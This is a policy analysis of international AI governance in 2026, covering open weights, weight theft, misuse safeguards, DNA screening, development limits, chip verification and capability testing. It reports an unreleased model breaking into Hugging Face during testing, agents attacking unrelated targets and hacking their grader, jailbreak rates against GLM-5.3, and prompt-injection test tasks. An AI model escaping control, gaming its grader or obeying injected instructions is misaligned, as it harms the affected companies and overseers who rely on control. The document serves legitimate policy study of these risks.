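Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, put the opposing case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. When his engineers turned to closed frontier models during the July attack, the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the engineers, who used GLM-5.2 instead. Delangue concluded that the world needs open models to defend itself, and that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI". He meant that attackers may be better equipped than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries may have abilities that everyone else lacks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also describes him as advocating open tools as a way to spread control as well as ability.

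Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but others accept much of the argument. UK AISI lists benefits that a closed service cannot match. A hospital can run an open model without sending data to anyone, no supplier can alter or discontinue it, and safety researchers can study its inner workings. If publishing models were banned, countries without a frontier developer could depend on a few foreign companies, which might cut off service in a dispute.

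The July attack is weaker evidence against a danger level than it may seem. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier in hacking ability at release, but it was good enough for the job. A rule aimed only at the most dangerous models might well have left it available. Delangue could answer that defenders limited to older models will fall further behind if attackers get newer ones. That argument has some force when the attacker is an agent that escaped from a frontier company.

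Henry Papadatos, who runs the French safety organization SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox test supports his point about speed. But defenders can use the same capabilities to find and repair flaws, and which side gains more probably depends on how quickly the weaker organizations install updates.

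Developers can also give defenders the strongest models without publishing them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, and how they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This addresses the worry about defence better than the worry about power, because Anthropic chose who received access. Governments could partly address the worry about power by agreeing on who qualifies, so that a hospital network in Kenya can apply on the same terms as one in Ohio. The Kenyan network would still depend on a service that someone else controls.

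The argument that openness helps defenders is weakest for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, so giving everyone the same biological knowledge favours whoever attacks first. Publication rules could reasonably be stricter for biological abilities than for hacking.

Both camps signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026, a statement by nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers acknowledge the risk from "the removal or circumvention of safeguards" and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". This passage is among the developers' promises, not the governments',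 and commits nobody to a particular step. Neither the United States nor China signed, and no Chinese developer did, so the companies behind the strongest open models have not made even this acknowledgement.

### Protecting weights from theft

Theft has the same effect as publication, except that nobody responsible for the model chose to release it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the internet forum 4chan. LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards. If it had been, the harm could have crossed borders, and no government could have blocked or recalled the copies.

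Weak rules on model security help thieves only in countries that host valuable weights, and these are not always the countries where developers train. A company that trains in California and serves European customers from a data centre near London has a full copy of the weights in Britain, and thieves will try whichever site is easier to steal from.

A requirement to secure model weights is easier to enforce abroad than a publication rule because the developer decides where its copies go. The developer's home government can allow copies only in countries that meet an agreed security standard, much as the Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise each other's certificates only if the certificates meet its minimum standards. Countries that want the data centres hosting these models then have a reason to comply. This works less well for a country that trains its own frontier models,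 because it can leave them poorly secured without anyone's permission. Governments that hope to steal weights have no interest in helping others secure them, so an agreement cannot rely on goodwill.

Companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, so a race to lower standards is less likely for security than for testing. But a company will spend only enough to protect its own business, and a stolen model that helped start an epidemic would harm other people far more than the company.

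The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the buildings and machines that hold them. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection. Countries need to agree on which attackers the protection must withstand, but their rules on staff vetting and hardware can differ. A 2024 report by the research organization RAND defines five levels of security, from stopping amateur hackers to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Two countries could require the same level and reach it by different means.

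Securing a dangerous model also helps only until an equally dangerous open model appears. If one appears six months later, even perfect security will have delayed access to that capability by only six months. The EU's Code of Practice takes this into account, because its security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A release in China can therefore end a security duty in the EU without any change to European law.

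Guarding a strong model's files also does not stop rivals from training their own models on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities that Chinese firms extracted from American models this way. This claim is hard to check, and the committee is pressing for action against those firms. If the claim is right, even a uniform security standard would slow the spread of abilities less than governments might expect.

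### Safeguards against misuse

Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and putting filters around it. How well a government can enforce them depends on who runs the model.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Works until users find a way around it | The new owner can often reverse it |
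| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them for every customer | Only if the new owner installs them |
| Monitoring and bans | The provider can spot a pattern and close an account | None |
| Repairing a weakness | Reaches all customers at once | Reaches only those who download the new version |
| Withdrawal | Possible within hours | Impossible |

Misuse of a hosted service can cause harm abroad, and the harm may be permanent. But the provider can stop further misuse, its home government can order it to, and other governments can threaten its sales. For hosted services, one lax country is therefore a serious problem but usually a correctable one. For a downloadable model, a rule on safeguards is almost entirely a rule on publication, because nobody can carry it out afterwards.

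Attackers can choose among services, so protection across hosted models depends on the most permissive provider whose model is good enough for the attack. Safeguards currently differ widely between providers. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, which never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and designed the test, so its figures need independent confirmation. In CAISI's tests, the earlier GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten long tasks that involved building an attack without a stated harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

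Developers with weak safeguards can lead others to weaken theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change. Even so, lowering safeguards in response to a rival is the kind of behavior Sandler expects with weakest-link goods.

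A common minimum for hosted models should therefore cover every country with a near-frontier provider, and it can be narrow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the Security Council that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Few people have a legitimate need for help making a contagious pathogen, and biologists who do can apply for special access. Above that minimum, countries can set different rules. Much hacking work is equally useful for attack and defence, and Hugging Face's experience shows that overly strict safeguards also do harm. One government could let any registered security firm use a model's full abilities while another requires a licence for each project, provided both can find out quickly when someone abuses the access.

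### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets a dangerous design from a model still has to make the organism, and most people would have to order the DNA from a company that manufactures it. A company that screens orders compares each one with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook, so it still helps after the rules on models have failed.

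The weakness of screening DNA orders is that customers can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that has screened orders voluntarily since 2009, say they account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity, but their screening provides much less than 80 percent protection. Suppose model safeguards stop 90 of 100 would-be attackers, and the other ten order DNA. If every supplier screens and nine of those orders are caught, one attacker gets through. If a single supplier is known not to screen, all ten can order from it and get through.

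Customs officers are unlikely to stop unscreened DNA, since a small tube fits in an ordinary envelope. Importing countries can require their laboratories to buy only from companies that screen, which helps with careless buyers but not determined ones. Screening is thus also a weakest-link requirement, and it has to cover more countries than a rule on publishing weights, because many more can make DNA than can train a frontier model. Small machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory further increase the number of countries that can make it, so the rules must also cover the machines' manufacturers.

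Coverage is patchy even where rules exist. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 required that policy to be revised. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Not every company that screens does it well. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, 36 sent them.

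The two barriers are also less independent than the arithmetic assumes. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then improved it, and it caught nearly all of the designs most likely to work. A country that never installs such an update is in much the same position as one that never screened, so the common minimum must include a duty to keep the software up to date. Free screening tools already exist, and for countries with small DNA industries the main cost would be the staff to check customers. Richer countries could pay for those staff at modest expense, as they did, too reluctantly, for smallpox eradication.

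## Limits on developing AI that could escape human control

Rules on weights, safeguards and DNA orders guard against people who misuse a model. They would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because OpenAI had not released the model and nobody had told it to attack another company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. Some researchers, executives and politicians therefore want limits on development itself, which would apply before a company has anything to release.

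### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it requires | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody builds AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, in the best-known proposal |
| Limit on self-improvement | Nobody lets AI systems design and train their successors without human checks, or faster than an agreed pace | When people can check the work reliably |
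| Duty to stop | A developer halts work on a model unless it can show that the model will stay under control | When the developer produces the evidence |
| Coordinated slowdown | Several developers hold back together, for example under a cap on training compute | On a date or condition that the members choose |

The best-known proposal for a ban is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Euronews (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, did not sign it. Yet Suleyman had said of superintelligence that "until we can prove unequivocally that it is [safe], we shouldn't be inventing it", which comes close to endorsing a duty to stop.

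In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with a list of "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalize AI already in use. Any ban of this type faces that difficulty because nobody can test for superintelligence before someone has built it. Legislators therefore have to set the threshold lower, which also bans some systems that worry nobody. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

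The narrower ban is also hard to define, because leading companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. A workable rule would have to specify how much of that work people must check. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests speed limits that would prevent "full" but not partial recursive self-improvement.

Versions of the duty to stop differ mainly in how much proof they require. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to license AI companies and make them guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm it. Probably no developer could honestly give Aguirre's guarantee today, so his version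 might work as a ban for now.

Amodei's essay is also the main recent case for a slowdown. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks developers could greatly reduce the danger by spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave.

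### The argument for the same limits everywhere

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system that escaped human control could harm people in every country.
2. A single developer could create one.
3. A country that holds back while others press on will fall behind, and will then give up holding back.
4. Only a few countries have developers that could create such a system, so an agreement among those few would be enough.

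If the first three are true, a limit has to bind every capable country. The fourth makes the agreement look achievable.

People disagree most about the first premise. Software can copy itself across borders, so an escaped system could certainly reach other countries, but it is much less clear that it would do grave damage or that people could not stop it. The July break-in caused little economic damage and hurt nobody. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), some researchers object to calling the model "rogue", because it was pursuing a goal that people had set. OpenAI said the model had gone to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow testing goal. According to the same report, critics dismissed earlier warnings as a way to stir up excitement about AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public.

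The objection about goals doesn't lower the risk much, since a company whose servers a model has entered is no better off if the model was only trying to pass a test. The objection about damage is stronger. Amodei forecasts that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He assumes that such a swarm would be more capable than July's and about as badly aligned, so the forecast fails if alignment improves as fast as ability does. Evidence on this should arrive fairly soon, because his 12 months end in September 2027.

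Governments that doubt the danger can still accept some limits. They have more reason to join an agreement based on a duty to stop than one that bans superintelligence. A ban is equally restrictive whether or not the danger is real, but a duty to stop restricts developers little if the danger is small, because those whose models are easy to control can show it and continue. Such an agreement would depend on tests that everyone trusts.

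The second premise is the firmest, and it means the risk depends on the number of developers, not just the number of countries. Suppose two countries have seven frontier developers between them, and each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 percent. If both governments sign the same treaty but each supervises only its biggest company, most of that risk remains. However, a developer that ignores a limit may never build a dangerous system, or may build one and keep control of it. Breaking a development limit therefore raises the chance of disaster without making it certain, and nobody knows by how much.

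Whether the third premise holds depends on how long the restraint lasts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month pause would shrink that lead, and a two-year pause would probably reverse it. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American developers' published work and from their models' answers. The lead would then shrink by less than the length of the pause.

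There is also some evidence that governments will restrict AI on their own for a short time. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier systems and releasing them selectively, and that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. These restrictions lasted weeks and covered access to finished models, so they are weak evidence of whether a country would stop building new ones for a year.

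The first and third premises are also in tension. If a government were sure that the next system would escape control, it would have no reason to build it first, since its own people would be among the victims. In the earlier payoff example, a large enough harm would make dropping the safety tests unattractive even to a country that bore only half of it. Countries race because they think disaster is unlikely, or because they think they would be more careful than their rivals. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, sees the second belief inside the companies. In The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development to reduce risks*, he says they believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Agreeing on the facts would therefore reduce racing even without a treaty.

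The fourth premise is roughly true today, as it is for rules on publishing weights. Finke assumes a treaty between China and the members of NATO, then imagines a less capable country outside it acquiring enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. A list of capable countries could therefore be out of date within a year. The agreement can stay small only if its members monitor who is buying chips and keep their own models secure.

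### Two ways a departure can defeat the limit

A country that ignores a development limit can cause the harm the limit was meant to prevent. If one of its companies builds a system that escapes, every other country's restraint will only have delayed that harm. To prevent this, other countries have to deny that country the means to build such a system, by controlling chip exports and guarding model weights, or make its project safer by sharing their methods for controlling models. They can also prepare defences, but assuring one another that they are complying does not help.

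The other way is through competition and requires no accident. If China builds a controllable system while American companies hold back, or the reverse, the government that fell behind may drop its limits, and every developer would then race again. Suspicion alone can have this effect. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own in response. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

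Members need reassurance here, including evidence that their rivals are complying. They can also agree that the limit takes effect only once every country near the frontier has joined. The withdrawal terms should not tempt members to cheat. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before it withdraws, which is about the time the fastest data centre took to build. That would give the other members time to respond to an outsider that was catching up. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had shorter notice periods. A longer period would make the treaty more stable on paper, but a government that saw a rival pulling ahead might secretly break the limit.

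Export controls and coordination on safety can work against each other. Withholding chips from a country slows any dangerous project there, but also convinces its government that the limit on dangerous AI is a way to keep the country behind. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His plan might still work if the United States explained which controls it would lift and what evidence it would need in return.

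As with publication rules, a departure by a country far from the frontier has neither effect until that country gets closer.

### What companies and governments said in 2026

The leading companies began asking for outside control before most governments did. In June, Anthropic said that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible. A week later, OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, Fortune described a letter requesting tools to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

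Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September. It has three steps:

- **Evaluators inside companies.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. American companies would need the government's help, because competition law restricts such agreements.
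- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify it.

Altman quickly promised to adopt the first step, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position, so companies and countries further back have good reason to insist that somebody else set the pace. In the November essay, Amodei moved some way toward this by outlining legislation, though he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

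On 21 September, a group of national leaders brought together by Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's office listed 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries (Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates). Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list stayed open, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

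The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Despite its title, the Call contains no limit on development. A requirement to test before deployment would not have covered the July break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the model.

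Neither the United States nor China was on the original list. According to Aguirre's statement, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. At the Security Council on 23 September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against major powers that seek "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

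CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their Washington summit that week to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but made no major breakthroughs. The White House also said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Neither government announced a limit on developing the technology.

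At home, Trump chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Paris declaration of 9 November, which the French government calls the Paris Call, goes a little further on method by committing signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too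 weak.

The governments most willing to support controls mostly have no company that could break a development limit, and the two governments whose companies matter most have not accepted one. Smaller countries have some influence because they buy AI services and host data centres, but they cannot make a limit work by themselves.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can check a cap on training compute more easily than any other development limit, because large training runs need many specialized chips running for a long time. A recent AI chip performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take 10,000 chips about 116 days. The chips might draw 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. A one-gigawatt data centre draws 50 times as much power and is hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity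 company.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several ways of locating chips. The last row and right-hand column of this table add the most obvious limitations.

| Check | How established and intrusive it is | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Following export documents | Uses existing paperwork | Whether the buyer passed the chips on |
| Visiting the site | Established, invasive | What happens between visits |
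| Inspecting by video | Relatively established, invasive mainly during setup | Anything out of the camera's view |
| Timing a chip's replies | New, not invasive | What the chip is computing |
| Watching electricity use and buildings | Possible from outside | Whether the site is training models or serving customers |

A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Frankfurt. A reply from Beijing would take at least 50 milliseconds.

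These checks detect violations but do not stop them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialized AI chips, so it leaves open whether someone could break a limit with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. It also assesses only technical feasibility, and a government might reject a method that works because it does not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

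Limits on self-improvement are much harder to check. The chips that run a company's AI systems that do research look the same from outside as the chips that answer customers' questions, so an inspector can't learn who or what designed the next model by counting chips. A duty to stop is hard to check for a similar reason, since the proof that a model is under control is in the developer's test records. Amodei's embedded evaluators, which he compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks, are meant to fill this gap. An American company may well accept an American evaluator, but the United States and China would find it far harder to accept each other's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check limits on research itself, and acknowledges that the work could also help people evade those limits.

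Making a rule the same everywhere achieves little if nobody can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the same weapons for every member but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built up the world's largest biological weapons programme. If American officials cannot tell whether a Chinese laboratory is obeying a limit on AI self-improvement, they have as much reason to fear a secret lead as if China had never signed. A common rule still has some value, because it can shape national law and give employees grounds to report a breach. But countries would gain more by agreeing first on the limits they can verify and adding others as verification methods improve.

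### When ability grows faster than compute

A cap on compute is the easiest limit to check, but compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Finke points out that a cap would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below the amounts that developers commonly use, because better data and training methods would still improve the models. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

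Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year, and that governments cap training runs at 10^26 operations. After two years, a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that originally required 9 × 10^26 operations. To prevent that increase in capability, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. A developer could then reach the cap with about 1,100 chips instead of 10,000, using around 2 megawatts. Far more buildings could house such a project and far more countries could afford one, so inspectors would have more sites to watch and the agreement would need more members.

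In Finke's model of a treaty, members start with a strict cap and raise it in steps as the danger recedes. With efficiency rising this fast, they might have to lower the cap every year just to keep AI ability at the same level, and it is harder to persuade a parliament to accept a cap that keeps tightening than one that relaxes. Finke recommends that members agree on a fixed period and, at its start, set up a new organization to work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. That organization could also measure how much ability a given amount of compute produces, and raise or lower the cap accordingly.

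A limit on self-improvement would address the cause more directly, since AI systems that improve training methods are part of the reason compute is becoming a less useful measure. But it is also the hardest limit for outsiders to check. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring the largest developers to log how they use AI in research and show the logs to evaluators whom both sides accept. This would miss a small secret laboratory, but for now the companies with the most computing power are also the closest to building a system they could lose control of.

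## Common tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Regulators count compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are hard to measure. Testing the model is more direct, but it helps an agreement between countries only if their testers get comparable results.

Countries can attach different duties to the same test result. Suppose Japan requires a licence for any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, while Canada only requires the developer to send a notice. Companies can comply with both rules as long as the two countries measure scores the same way. If Canadian testers score a model at 35 percent and Japanese testers would score it at 55 percent, Canada can honestly certify that the model is below the threshold, and Japan would be wrong to rely on the certificate. Nobody could tell whether either country was meeting a common minimum. Bank regulators had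 the same problem when 32 banks assessed the same borrowers and calculated different capital requirements.

Some developers defend a model's safety with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that these arguments have no standard categories, so two teams that both claim "robustness" may mean quite different things.

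### One hacking test, choice by choice

The best public evidence on how much testers' choices matter comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed its name and mandate after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

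The network has run three joint exercises. In a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1. The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) describes its methods and results in detail.

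Half of the third exercise tested hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models, labelled E and F, "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break a code or get into a small computer system to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts per task, tools for running commands and Python programs, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

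| Choice | What the testers compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | InterCode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) | E solved 67.5% of InterCode and 10.5% of Cybench. F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Prompt | The standard instructions and two versions that guided the model's reasoning | On InterCode, E fell to 62–63% and F to 51–56% |
| Tools | All tools, or one tool removed | Small falls, because the models found ways around the gap |
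| Temperature (how random the model's choices are) | Five settings from 0.55 to 1.15 | On InterCode, E's average score fell by about 39% from the lowest setting to the highest. F's changed little |
| Attempts | Up to ten | Results grew steadier up to about five attempts, but not after that |
| Budget | 2.5 and 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |

The task set mattered most. If a government set a threshold of 50 percent, both models would score above it on InterCode and far below it on Cybench. The prompts mattered much less, and a statistical analysis of all the results together found they had no significant effect.

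The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. On InterCode, model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and model E did the same on 39. Testers can report the average success rate or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each try, its expected average is 10 percent, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The average is better for comparing models, while counting any success is closer to the position of an attacker who can keep trying.

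Time allowed made little difference here, but Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models. The two models in the exercise had mostly stopped making progress before a million tokens. A stronger model might use a longer run to solve a harder task, so a budget that is generous for one generation of models can be too small to show what the next can do. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting of researchers, lists weaknesses of current evaluations, including tests that give models a fraction of the compute they get in real use.

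The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues found that model E was sensitive to temperature and model F was not, but their summary of key findings reverses the two. A laboratory that took its settings from the summary would adjust the wrong model. A standard format that lists the settings used for each score would make such errors easier to catch.

### Fraud tests in nine languages

Singapore led the other half of the exercise, in which two more models acted as assistants with simulated tools. Model A was large and closed, and model B was smaller and open-weight. Some tasks openly asked for help with fraud or for someone's private data. In others, the request was harmless, but a malicious instruction was hidden in something the model had to read. The researchers adapted most of the tasks from public English test sets and translated all 156 into eight other languages.

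Depending on the language, model A behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, and model B in 14 to 35 percent. Model A scored 57 percent in English and 47 percent in Farsi, so it would have met a 50 percent threshold in English but not in Farsi. Model B scored higher in French (35 percent) than in English (24 percent). Two governments that each test in their own language can therefore disagree about a model without either making a mistake.

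Model B was safer in Farsi than in English on tasks involving private data, but the Canadian researchers who analysed the Farsi results think this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

Two other models graded the answers. The better grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an assistant may send personal data to a doctor without removing the names. The sample was also small, at 156 tasks. If a model's true pass rate is 50 percent, chance in the selection of tasks could easily move the result by 8 points either way.

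All these models were much weaker than the best of 2026, and the network chose them to study testing methods, not to rank them. The size of each effect will differ for today's models, but there is little reason to think the testing choices no longer matter.

### When the same threshold is wrong everywhere

A threshold needs both a test and a number, and most laws base the number on compute. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's 10^25, and the two may not count quite the same things. Both include later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The European Commission's guidelines also count compute used to generate artificial training data, but California's statute does not mention this compute.

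According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and some models took far fewer operations. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to backslashN's LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter on the post pointed out that because Kaplan said "most", Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, could have used more.

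According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a trigger of 10^26 can miss capable models if it is the only one, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. That would be a second gap, in addition to the one over unreleased models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and has proposed 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a rule that would burden it, although it already faces a trigger of 10^25 in Europe.

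Suppose one developer needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and a more efficient rival needs 7 × 10^25 for an equally capable one. If every government used California's compute threshold, they would all regulate the first model but not the second. At present the EU's rules cover both. The difference between the two laws therefore gives some crude protection against a threshold that is set too high, and agreeing on the higher one would remove that protection.

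Agreeing on the lower number would help only for a while, as the earlier arithmetic on training efficiency showed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure closer to ability, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's hope that developers will use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

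A fixed limit on loss could go out of date even faster than one on compute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A limit that seemed a year away at the old pace would be about seven weeks away at the new one.

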